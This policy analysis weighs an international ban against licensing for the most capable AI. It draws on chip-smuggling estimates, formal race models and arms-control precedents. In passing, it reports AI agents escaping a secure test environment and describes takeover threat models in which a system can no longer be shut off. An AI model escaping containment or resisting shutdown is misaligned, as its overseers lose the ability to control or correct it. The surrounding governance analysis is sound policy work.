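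The nuclear record is less reassuring for AI because AI training methods keep improving. Japan can stay a few months from a bomb for decades because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes. A country with a fixed number of AI chips gets closer to a given capability every year as training methods improve, without taking any decision that others could object to. A ban on research would slow this down, while a licensing system would probably speed it up.

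Levite and Dalton think it would be politically, legally and technically infeasible to ban threshold status itself. They instead want states that approach it to accept more transparency and greater liabilities. An AI treaty could similarly tie inspections to breakout time. For example, the owner of a cluster that could finish a forbidden run within six months might have to accept resident inspectors, while the owner of a smaller one would get occasional visits. Military threats are riskier. Levite and Dalton warn that some states may conclude from the American and Israeli war with Iran that the threshold doesn't protect them and that they need the weapon.

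### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst precedent for a ban. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it through Biopreparat, which officially developed medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation, but they badly underestimated the programme until 1989, 17 years after the signing, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected.

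The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, so by secretly violating the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union could gain an arsenal with no American equivalent. But many Soviet scientists believed the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat, later said he had assumed so until he toured former American sites in 1991. The convention gave neither side a way to check, which made it easy for Soviet officials to justify their own violation by pointing to an imagined American one. An AI ban without inspections would also make it easy for governments to justify cheating on the assumption that others were doing the same.

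The case also shows that lawful activity can still provide cover for violations of a ban. The convention prohibited weapons but not vaccines, and a vaccine plant uses much of the same equipment as a weapons plant. Under MIRI's draft, a data centre that serves existing models would provide similar cover.

The Soviet case does not show that a secret AI programme could last as long. The convention had no inspectors and no register of equipment, whereas an AI treaty would probably have both. AI training at scale also needs specialised chips from a handful of factories, while a biological weapons laboratory could use common equipment. But the Soviet programme needed years to produce anything useful, and an AI project with enough chips might need only months, so even a far better detection system than the one that failed in the 1970s and 1980s could be too slow.

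It is also troubling that so many people kept quiet about the Soviet programme. Many verification plans rely on whistleblowers, but the programme ran for 17 years before a senior insider exposed it to the West. Informers would have faced severe punishment and had no treaty to protect them. But a government with a secret AI project could make similar threats, and the project might need only a few hundred people.

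### What chip smuggling reveals

Smuggling provides the largest recent evidence about hidden computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. In a single cluster, that much computing power could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 44 days.

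Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. The first method added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second method estimated how many sellers operate in China and how much each one handles, and gave a median of about 700,000. It is reassuring that the two results roughly agree, but both depend heavily on guesses about what reporters and prosecutors miss.

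Epoch AI's most important guess is that investigators have discovered about 25 per cent of smuggled chips, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so a treaty negotiator shouldn't quote the figure as a measured chance of catching a smuggler. The figure also covers discovery at any time, including long after the chips have arrived.

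Epoch AI estimates that the alleged Super Micro scheme involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 100,000-chip cluster in the table. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China. Even so, a single scheme could credibly move enough chips for a top-tier training run before anyone stopped it.

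Smuggled chips are not the same as a secret project, because they are spread among many small sellers and buyers, and most of the customers want them for ordinary business. Selling them is also legal in China, so the United States has been trying to enforce its rules without help from the Chinese government, which is best placed to find the chips. Under a treaty, China would have promised to help. The smuggling is therefore better evidence of what happens to countries left outside a licensing system than of how China would behave inside one.

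A ban might also weaken the trade. If nobody may train the most capable systems, companies have less reason to pay a premium for the best chips, though they would still want some to run existing models. A government that wanted a secret project would still buy them. Licensing keeps commercial demand high and gives companies without a license a strong reason to pay that premium.

### How likely inspectors are to find a hidden project

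There is no reliable public estimate of the overall probability that a large secret project would be discovered. The best starting point is a count of the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI data that puts the world's stock of leading AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres gives the location of only 15 per cent of the total. *How to Catch a GPU* expects that investigators could trace many of the chips without a known owner, leaving about a million, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, but not evidence that one exists.

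The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China together could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The remaining 1.5 per cent of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips. If each matched an H100 and all of them worked together, they could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 96 days. Yet the project calculates that a country hiding that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

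Ninety-six days is the time needed to break Aguirre's cap, while the decade is the time needed to overtake the rest of the world under the project's plan. In that plan, lawful developers have nearly all the chips, and the two governments raise the permitted level of capability together. Under a ban with a fixed limit, lawful developers would not advance, so a drafter of such a ban should not rely on the decade figure.

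Estimates for a whole project are mostly informed guesses. The critic who wanted to dismantle the supply chain thought espionage was more than 70 per cent likely to uncover a secret project, assuming the great powers had already destroyed their own chip factories. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calls it "highly unlikely" that a secret network of small sites could stay hidden, mainly because so many people would know about it. MIRI has also tightened its draft's definition of a monitored cluster to make such a network more expensive. The paper's judgement is reasonable for a private group, but the Soviet case is a reason for more doubt when the network is run by a state that can imprison informers.

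Any such percentage also needs a time period. If 70 per cent is the chance of exposure over five years, and the risk is constant, the chance is about 21 per cent per year and only 17 per cent during a single 290-day run. If 70 per cent is the chance over one year, the chance of exposure during the same run is 62 per cent. Two governments given the same 70 per cent figure may therefore make different decisions about cheating because they assume different time periods.

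Large data centres are easier for inspectors to find, at least for now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Scher considers large data centres "probably pretty detectable", partly because companies announce them, which a secret project wouldn't do. The amount of computation chips perform per watt also increases about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for three years, the same computing capacity would need only about 32 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* does not study deliberate concealment in depth, and it notes that intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public researchers can.

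Whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip depend less on the size of a site than other methods do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that both could still work if developers spread their training over many small clusters. If inspectors can follow every new chip from the factory, they only have to find the chips that already existed when the treaty began, and that stock would shrink as the chips wore out.

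The first months of a treaty are therefore the best time to look for hidden chips, and an amnesty would help. Many owners of smuggled chips are ordinary companies that might declare them if they could keep using them. The United States has already given a different group similar permission. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in June that US guidance let firms that had bought controlled chips without a licence keep operating them until further notice. FDD's brief criticises the guidance for including no new enforcement measures. A treaty could offer the same permission to owners who register their chips and admit inspectors, and could treat any unregistered chip found after the amnesty ends as evidence of a violation.

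## Testing whether a licensed top tier feeds a race

A licensing treaty could fail even if nobody cheats. If five companies hold licences for top-tier AI, each may still rush to beat the other four, and the treaty will have made the race lawful without slowing it. Supporters of a ban often raise this objection, to which supporters of licensing reply that the race is already under way and that a licence is one of the few tools that could slow it.

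### The charge and the reply

The objection combines three claims:

- A licence makes building the top tier respectable.
- Developers treat the permitted limit as a target.
- Licensees earn profits that they can spend on lobbying for higher limits.

*AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats*, a newsletter essay, makes a version of the argument about respectability. It says that a licence lowers the risk of established companies' investments, and that government is almost the only source of legitimacy besides consumer demand. The companies' behaviour seems consistent with this. Soon after Sam Altman asked Congress for licensing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said much the same, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*.

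The reply is that a licence would add little respectability, because the leading companies already build the most capable AI in public and raise enormous sums without one. A regulator that refuses an application and publishes its reasons also makes building such AI less respectable. A licensed industry doesn't always grow, either. The American nuclear regulator approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, though high costs and weak demand for electricity were major reasons.

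The charge is more convincing for a tier that nobody has entered yet. If a treaty sets out how to apply for permission to build superintelligence, investors can reasonably conclude that governments expect somebody to build it. Keep the Future Human warns that once a company has built it, there will be "enormous pressure to use or deploy it".

Developers may treat a limit as a target because they have to guess what their rivals will do. A company that planned a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP under a limit of 5 × 10^26 may go up to the limit because it assumes that everyone else will. Licensees may also lobby for higher limits. If a higher limit is worth $10 billion to a licensee, spending $100 million on lobbying is profitable if it raises the chance of getting that limit by more than one percentage point. Even an honest regulator would face this problem, because the lobbying is aimed at the governments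 that set the limits.

However, a licence can also cap the number of racers, make safety a condition of entry, and remove each developer's fear that a rival is skipping precautions. Developers do appear to have that fear. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). This pressure also suggests a more innocent reason for Altman's request. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, political economist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support regulation because common rules ease the pressure to sacrifice safety.

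### A model of a race to build the first AI

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is the best-known formal model of such a race. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

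A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

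s × e / µ = 1/n, or s = µ / (e × n).

If this comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If they have no information about capabilities, s = 2 / (1 × 2) = 1, and there is no risk. If each team knows only its own capability x, its safety is x / (en − e + 1), or x/2 in this case. Weaker teams therefore take more risk, and the average risk of disaster is 33 per cent. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e. A leader that is only 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 per cent risk of disaster, and the average risk over all possible leads is 42 per cent.

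| Case (µ = 2) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

These results come from a formula and are not forecasts, but they show which features of a licence matter. Cutting the number of teams from five to two lowers the risk in every column, though there are exceptions at other settings. For example, if µ is 10, e is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

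In the model, a single team takes full precautions because it has no rivals, which seems to favour an exclusive international project. But the model assumes that a team that wants complete safety knows how to achieve it, and nobody knows how to make top-tier AI completely safe.

Less enmity between competitors also helps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a promise by developers to share very large profits. A treaty could make such a promise a condition of the licence. This would probably reduce enmity more between rival companies than between the United States and China, which are competing over power as well as money.

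The model has no regulator, but it is easy to add one. If every licensee must keep its safety at 0.9 or higher, the risk of disaster can't exceed 10 per cent, however many teams there are. The teams would be better off too. In the two-team race where everything is public, each team's average payoff is 0.29, but it would be 0.5 if a regulator forced both to take full precautions. This is the strongest argument for licensing in the model, and it depends on inspectors being able to measure each team's safety level, s. If they can only check that a developer ran the agreed tests, actual safety may be well below the level on the licence.

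They would also need to catch developers who cheat on safety. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a related model in which teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and a careless team earns nothing if others find it out. If a careless team works 1.5 times as fast as its one careful rival, it gets 60 per cent of the market instead of 50, so carelessness stops paying once the chance of exposure in each round is above about 17 per cent. This counts only the income earned during the race. A company that expects an enormous prize for finishing first would accept a much higher risk of exposure.

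### What rivals know about each other

Licensing could add to the risk by revealing how close developers are to one another, since they have to report their plans, admit inspectors and wait for approvals. In the table, making capabilities public raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent for two bitter rivals. Taken literally, this is a reason to keep applications secret, but that conflicts with the case for publishing a regulator's decisions and reasons. One compromise is to publish them only after the developer has released the model.

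Later models weaken the result, and some reverse it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so that the team with the best score does not always win. In this model, public information leads rivals who learn that they are far apart to compete less, but leads those who learn that they are close to cut precautions drastically. Public information is safer than private information unless small leads almost decide the race. They cite the atomic bomb as an example of the harm that ignorance can do. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support it had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

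Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, change the model more fundamentally by letting two firms adjust their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed, and the danger begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. Each firm can race or "pace", which means moving no faster than safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. What happens depends on the hazard, the rate at which racing brings on disaster:

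- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable, and always racing is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so firms pace at a lower level of danger. These firms care only about their own lost profits, and would restrain themselves sooner if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

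In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm races if it expects the other to race and paces if it expects the other to pace, so a treaty would only have to change what the firms expect. That would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Commentators often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, but *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, disputes this.

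Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its internal progress for six months, and g is 0.5, it can build a lead worth three months of work at top speed before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators such as METR track their internal work. A licence would require them to do so. Armstrong and colleagues reach a different result because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other. News that a rival is close can then only frighten a team, whereas in a continuing contest it also deters cheating.

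Transparency does not always help even there. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that can never restart once they stop, and neither is sure that the other is rational. When they trust each other very little, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, quicker detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm waits to see the other stop before stopping. Licensing can avoid this standoff by setting one date for all licensees to stop.

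### Close rivals and small budgets

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make the race more dangerous, which favours issuing few licences. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because each assumes it will suffer from a rival's disaster anyway and may as well try to win.

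But firms in the same model divide their resources between speed and safety, and when there are few firms, giving each one more resources can make the outcome safer. A treaty that licensed three developers and then capped their computing power might therefore lead them to cut back on safety first. A drafter could reduce this danger by setting aside extra compute that licensees may use only for safety research.

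A shared limit may also bring competitors level, because the leaders reach it and wait while the others catch up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Anthony Aguirre, 2026) finds that two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly equal. In its model, a race carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning safely is worth 1. If the harm from a catastrophe is also 1, the risk reduces the value of racing by only 0.15. If the harm is 10, the risk reduces it by 1.5, which is more than winning is worth, and a moratorium can be in both states' interest. However, a state that is behind may go on racing after the leader pauses, because the pause gives it a chance to overtake.

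A wide gap is not clearly safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a state that is behind won't use a risky technology until it catches up, provided it is not very capable or the rivalry is moderate. In a summary of an earlier version, Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. The effect of a shared limit on the United States and China is therefore uncertain.

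There is a little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Participants did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, although the researchers had expected them to.

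A further analysis of 338 participants found that the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were ahead tended to take fewer risks, and those who fell behind took more. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and a game between strangers differs greatly from a contest between companies. Still, the result supports the idea that a licence could calm a race by assuring each developer that the others are following the rules. Warnings of danger may help less, since higher risks changed players' behaviour so little.

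All these models treat the rules as set from outside. In them, the racers don't lobby to raise a limit, and getting permission doesn't make anyone more respectable. The models are therefore a much better test of the defence of licensing than of the charge that it feeds a race. They also reduce safety to a quantity that a developer can choose or that grows at a known rate, which makes both licensing and pacing look easier than they are.

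### Warheads and cruisers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is the best-known agreement that allows some states a dangerous technology and forbids it to others. It recognised the five countries that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. All members promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for it and doesn't limit the five countries' arsenals.

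The treaty probably helped limit how many countries joined the nuclear arms race. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. But the treaty did not slow the United States and the Soviet Union, which owned nearly all of the world's warheads. The world's stock grew from about 38,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen to about 12,000, mainly because the Cold War ended and the two governments agreed to limits in separate agreements.

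This shows that limiting the number of participants is not enough to stop a race, and that a licence also has to limit what each participant may build. It does not prove that permission fed the race, which had started two decades before the treaty.

The unkept promise also had a political cost. India refused to join and called the treaty discriminatory. In 2017, 122 countries, many of them frustrated by the slow pace of disarmament, voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. An AI treaty could cause similar resentment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only countries that accept international safeguards may import the best chips, while a partnership led by the United States trains the most capable models. Countries that accept safeguards but are outside the partnership would get chips but would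 have to trust others with the top tier. If the treaty promises them a share in the top tier later, it should set a deadline and specify what happens if the licensees miss it.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is better evidence that limits become targets. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships and, with a few exceptions, stopped building new ones for ten years. They limited cruisers, which are smaller, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but did not limit how many a country could build. All five navies then built cruisers close to the maximum. The first American ones, the Pensacola class, displaced 9,100 tons and carried ten 8-inch guns.

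A conference in 1927 failed to agree on limits to cruiser numbers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set them, and navies turned to large cruisers with 6-inch guns. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty system, and the main limits expired at the end of 1936.

The cruiser rule resembled a licence with a size limit, and the maximum quickly became the normal size. The halt in battleship building was closer to a ban, and countries shifted their rivalry to the ships that remained legal. Even so, the treaty stopped the most expensive part of the naval race for more than a decade, and a cruiser was much less dangerous than a battleship. A compute cap differs because better algorithms steadily weaken it, whereas better design could never turn a cruiser into a battleship.

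### Companies that ask to slow down

Executives have said that they would slow down together but not alone. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported it the same day. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing new models.

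The models predict this behavior from companies that sincerely prefer a slower race but don't trust their rivals to join them, though critics can take it as proof that the companies want credit for restraint without giving anything up. Their releases are therefore weak evidence of how they would behave under a limit that bound everyone. There is some evidence that a company can stop by itself for a while. Later that month OpenAI said it was pausing training for a second time, after its agents again escaped a secure test environment.

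American competition law makes a voluntary slowdown harder. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claim that the executives' statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that a company may decide on its own to slow down, but object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs don't oppose the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

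The suit contains only allegations, but the distinction it draws is useful to a drafter. Companies that each obey a legal limit don't have to make a deal with one another. Amodei had already asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Either a licensing law or a ban would be a firmer basis than talks, so in this respect the lawsuit strengthens the case for public rules without favouring either kind.

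Shareholders also put pressure on developers, increasingly so as companies such as Anthropic turn to the stock market. Suppose a treaty delays every licensee's profits by one year. An investor who discounts future income by 10 per cent a year would value those profits about 9 per cent less. A company that pauses alone faces the same delay and may also lose customers permanently. Investors therefore have good reason to punish a lone pause more than a shared one, which helps the case for a common limit.

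They also have reason to want that limit raised. If only a few companies may hold a licence, it becomes one of their most valuable assets, and executives whose pay depends on the share price will want to get as much from it as possible. This remains a prediction, because there is little public evidence so far that shareholders have changed a release date. Governments could weaken the incentive by fixing the limit for several years at a time, while keeping the power to lower it in an emergency. Companies would then have fewer occasions to lobby.

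### Where the race goes under a ban

A ban removes the legal reward for reaching the top tier, but the companies that wanted it still exist and can lobby to end the ban, just as licensees can lobby for a higher limit. They would have no income from top-tier systems to spend on lobbying, though the largest earn plenty from other products. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of superintelligence and legal personality, points out that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or offshore. It also names human cloning and biological and chemical weapons as positive examples of red lines.

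A ban that covers too few countries mostly changes which developer leads. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Even under a worldwide ban, companies could compete to build the largest permitted systems, and a lower limit would let more of them take part. At 40 per cent efficiency, a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days takes about 290,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost roughly $9 billion at 2025 prices. A run of 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes about 290 H100-equivalents, which would cost roughly $9 million, an amount thousands of companies could afford. A crowded race below a low limit is much less dangerous than a race between five companies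 at the top, but only while the limit stays well below the level at which systems become dangerous. Competitors would have a strong incentive to look for methods that get more capability from the permitted compute.

The rivalry could also move to chips. If governments may not train top-tier models but may own as many data centres as they like, each has a reason to build more in case the ban collapses. The research limits and inspections in MIRI's draft would leave less room for such rivalry, but countries could still compete over how many monitored chips they own. A drafter worried about this should also cap the number each country may own.

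A race is hardest to stop in state programmes. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A law that stops only companies could end the first race and speed up the second, because the armed forces could use the researchers and chips that companies no longer need. Licensing has the same weakness if it exempts government laboratories. The weakness would be worse under a ban, because an exempt government would have no lawful competitors and very little reason to give up its exemption.

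## Planning how each can be undone

Governments will have to choose between licensing and banning the most capable AI before they know how dangerous it is, so some may choose wrongly. The harm from a wrong choice depends largely on how quickly a later government can reverse it, and the agreement's drafters can make reversal easier or harder.

### A mistaken ban and a mistaken licence

Until governments lift a mistaken ban, people go without the benefits of AI that would have been safe. A mistaken licence lets a developer build AI that turns out to be dangerous, and the danger may remain after the regulator withdraws the licence.

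Theft is the clearest example, because a regulator can order a developer to delete a model's weights, but that won't delete copies that have already been stolen. The AI Futures Project writes in *How to pace the US frontier* that American companies are far from secure against foreign states, and that China could obtain superhuman AI right after an American company builds it.

A dangerous system may also prevent people from shutting it down. The AI Futures Project expects an AI takeover to involve many steps. At an early step, a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, and at a late one, more than a billion people are dead. A licence becomes impossible to revoke at an early step, possibly before the system has hurt anybody.

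Even an obedient system can become too useful to withdraw. In the *AI 2040* scenario, AI automates a large part of the economy while people are still in charge. Revoking these systems' licences would halt much of the economy, so few governments would dare to do it.

Lifting a ban wouldn't undo all of its damage either, because people who die waiting for a cure don't benefit when it arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence that, if only people alive today count, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He compares the decision to risky surgery. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, objected that the patient has no say in this analysis about whether to operate.

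If top-tier AI would prevent six million deaths a year, as assumed earlier, each extra year of a ban would result in the deaths of 0.075 per cent of the people alive today. Considering only those deaths, another year is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. A ban would stop being worthwhile once researchers were learning too little to lower the risk by that much each year.

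But the ban might not end then. If governments had a 50 per cent chance each year of lifting a ban that was no longer justified, it would last two years too long on average, and 12 million more people would die. At 10 per cent, it would last ten years too long on average, and 60 million more would die. The argument that a ban is the safer mistake therefore depends partly on how easily governments can lift it.

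### What makes a ban hard to lift

Papers and saved models would survive a ban, but much of the skill needed to run a large training project lies with people who would find other work. The United States had this problem with Fogbank, a classified material it needed in the 2000s to refurbish old nuclear warheads. It had torn down the plant, kept few records and lost most of the staff, so it spent years and tens of millions of dollars learning to make the material again.

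A similar delay in restarting AI development would be tolerable after a long ban and might even be useful. Losing the people who study safety would be worse, because the ban can't end without their work. A treaty should therefore fund safety teams for as long as it lasts.

The agency that enforces the ban may also resist ending it. Its officials would take the blame for a disaster that happened after the ban was lifted, but nobody would blame them for a cure that the ban prevented. Their jobs would also depend on the ban.

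The moratorium on commercial whaling shows how a temporary rule can become permanent. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to keep the decision under review, assess whale stocks by 1990, and consider new limits. Its scientists developed a method for setting catch limits that would not endanger a whale population, and the commission accepted it in 1994.

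The limits are still zero. Raising them takes three-quarters of the votes, and many members had come to oppose whaling no matter how many whales there were. The commission never agreed on the inspection rules that were supposed to accompany the new method. Norway had lodged a formal objection, so the moratorium does not bind it, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling too.

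The whaling moratorium is a poor model for a ban that is supposed to end. Its text gave a date for an assessment but didn't specify a result that would lift the ban, and countries that still wanted to hunt whales stopped expecting the science to make a difference. People who wanted to protect whales can fairly call the moratorium a success, because several species have recovered.

### Stored-up chips and methods

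Another objection is that a ban could end too abruptly. Companies might keep buying chips and finding better methods during a ban, then use everything at once when it ended. The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" that could lead to a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolves.

A model in Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes it possible to estimate the size of the jump. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Each year of waiting therefore doubles the speed at which a developer can restart. After a pause of τ years, the same progress takes T years, where

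2^T = 1 + (2^1.5 − 1) / 2^τ.

| Length of pause | Time for the same progress afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| 1 year | 11 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months |
| 5 years | 29 days |

The growth in chips could also end the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a country that is six months behind the leader and gets most of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, the other country needs 12 months to catch up. If both keep adding chips during a two-year pause, it would then need only 5.7 months to catch up in secret. Inspections would therefore have to be faster and would cost more, and in Gan's example the two countries stop finding the agreement worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates.

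There is some historical evidence for a jump. The nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a series it had prepared in advance, and ran more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. In AI, one reading of OpenAI's 2026 results is that a single model incorporated two years of pretraining research at once.

But the 29-day figure assumes that computing power grows about a thousandfold during the five-year pause. Companies would be unlikely to buy that many chips if they couldn't train top-tier AI on them. If the stock of chips stayed the same, the model's estimate would be 18 months, however long the pause lasted. A ban on research would also slow the development of new methods, and developers couldn't test the ones that only work at large scale.

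A planned ending also doesn't have to be fast. In Gan's model, a developer that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the difference into safety research. If the developer first spends a period entirely on safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, even when safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. The 75 per cent is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

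The jump is therefore a risk mainly if an agreement collapses. A drafter can reduce it by capping the number of chips each country may own and by raising the compute cap in steps when the ban ends. The AI Futures Project wants to discourage collapse with "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side would expect to lose its chips if the agreement broke down.

### Exit conditions that evidence can settle

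Published conditions for ending a ban, including those from MIRI, Aguirre and the 2025 statement, are brief. The full statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Another MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), would end a halt when humanity has "justified confidence" that development will not cause catastrophe.

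| Condition | What would show that it is met | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Years-long record of solved problems (Scher and colleagues) | Solutions to a list of problems agreed in advance | The list and the number of years |
| "Provable safety guarantees" (Keep the Future Human) | A proof that others can check | An exact statement of what to prove |
| "Broad scientific consensus" (Future of Life Institute) | A survey of named experts | Who votes, and what share must agree |
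| "Strong public buy-in" (Future of Life Institute) | Referendums or repeated polls | The countries, the question and the majority |
| "Justified confidence" (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*) | Nothing specific | Whose confidence, and on what evidence |

The record of solved problems is the easiest to turn into a test that researchers could fail. The test could be a blind audit, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and other teams try to find it. Anthropic ran a small version in 2025, and three of four teams succeeded. A treaty could require a much longer run of successes. Finding 20 hidden goals out of 20 would show with 95 per cent confidence that auditors miss fewer than about 14 per cent. Showing that they miss fewer than 1 per cent would take about 300 successes in a row.

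Passing would not prove that researchers can find unwanted goals in the models they want to permit. A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, and under a ban researchers can practise only on weaker models. A treaty could deal with this by permitting only the next level of capability after each pass, and requiring new tests at that level.

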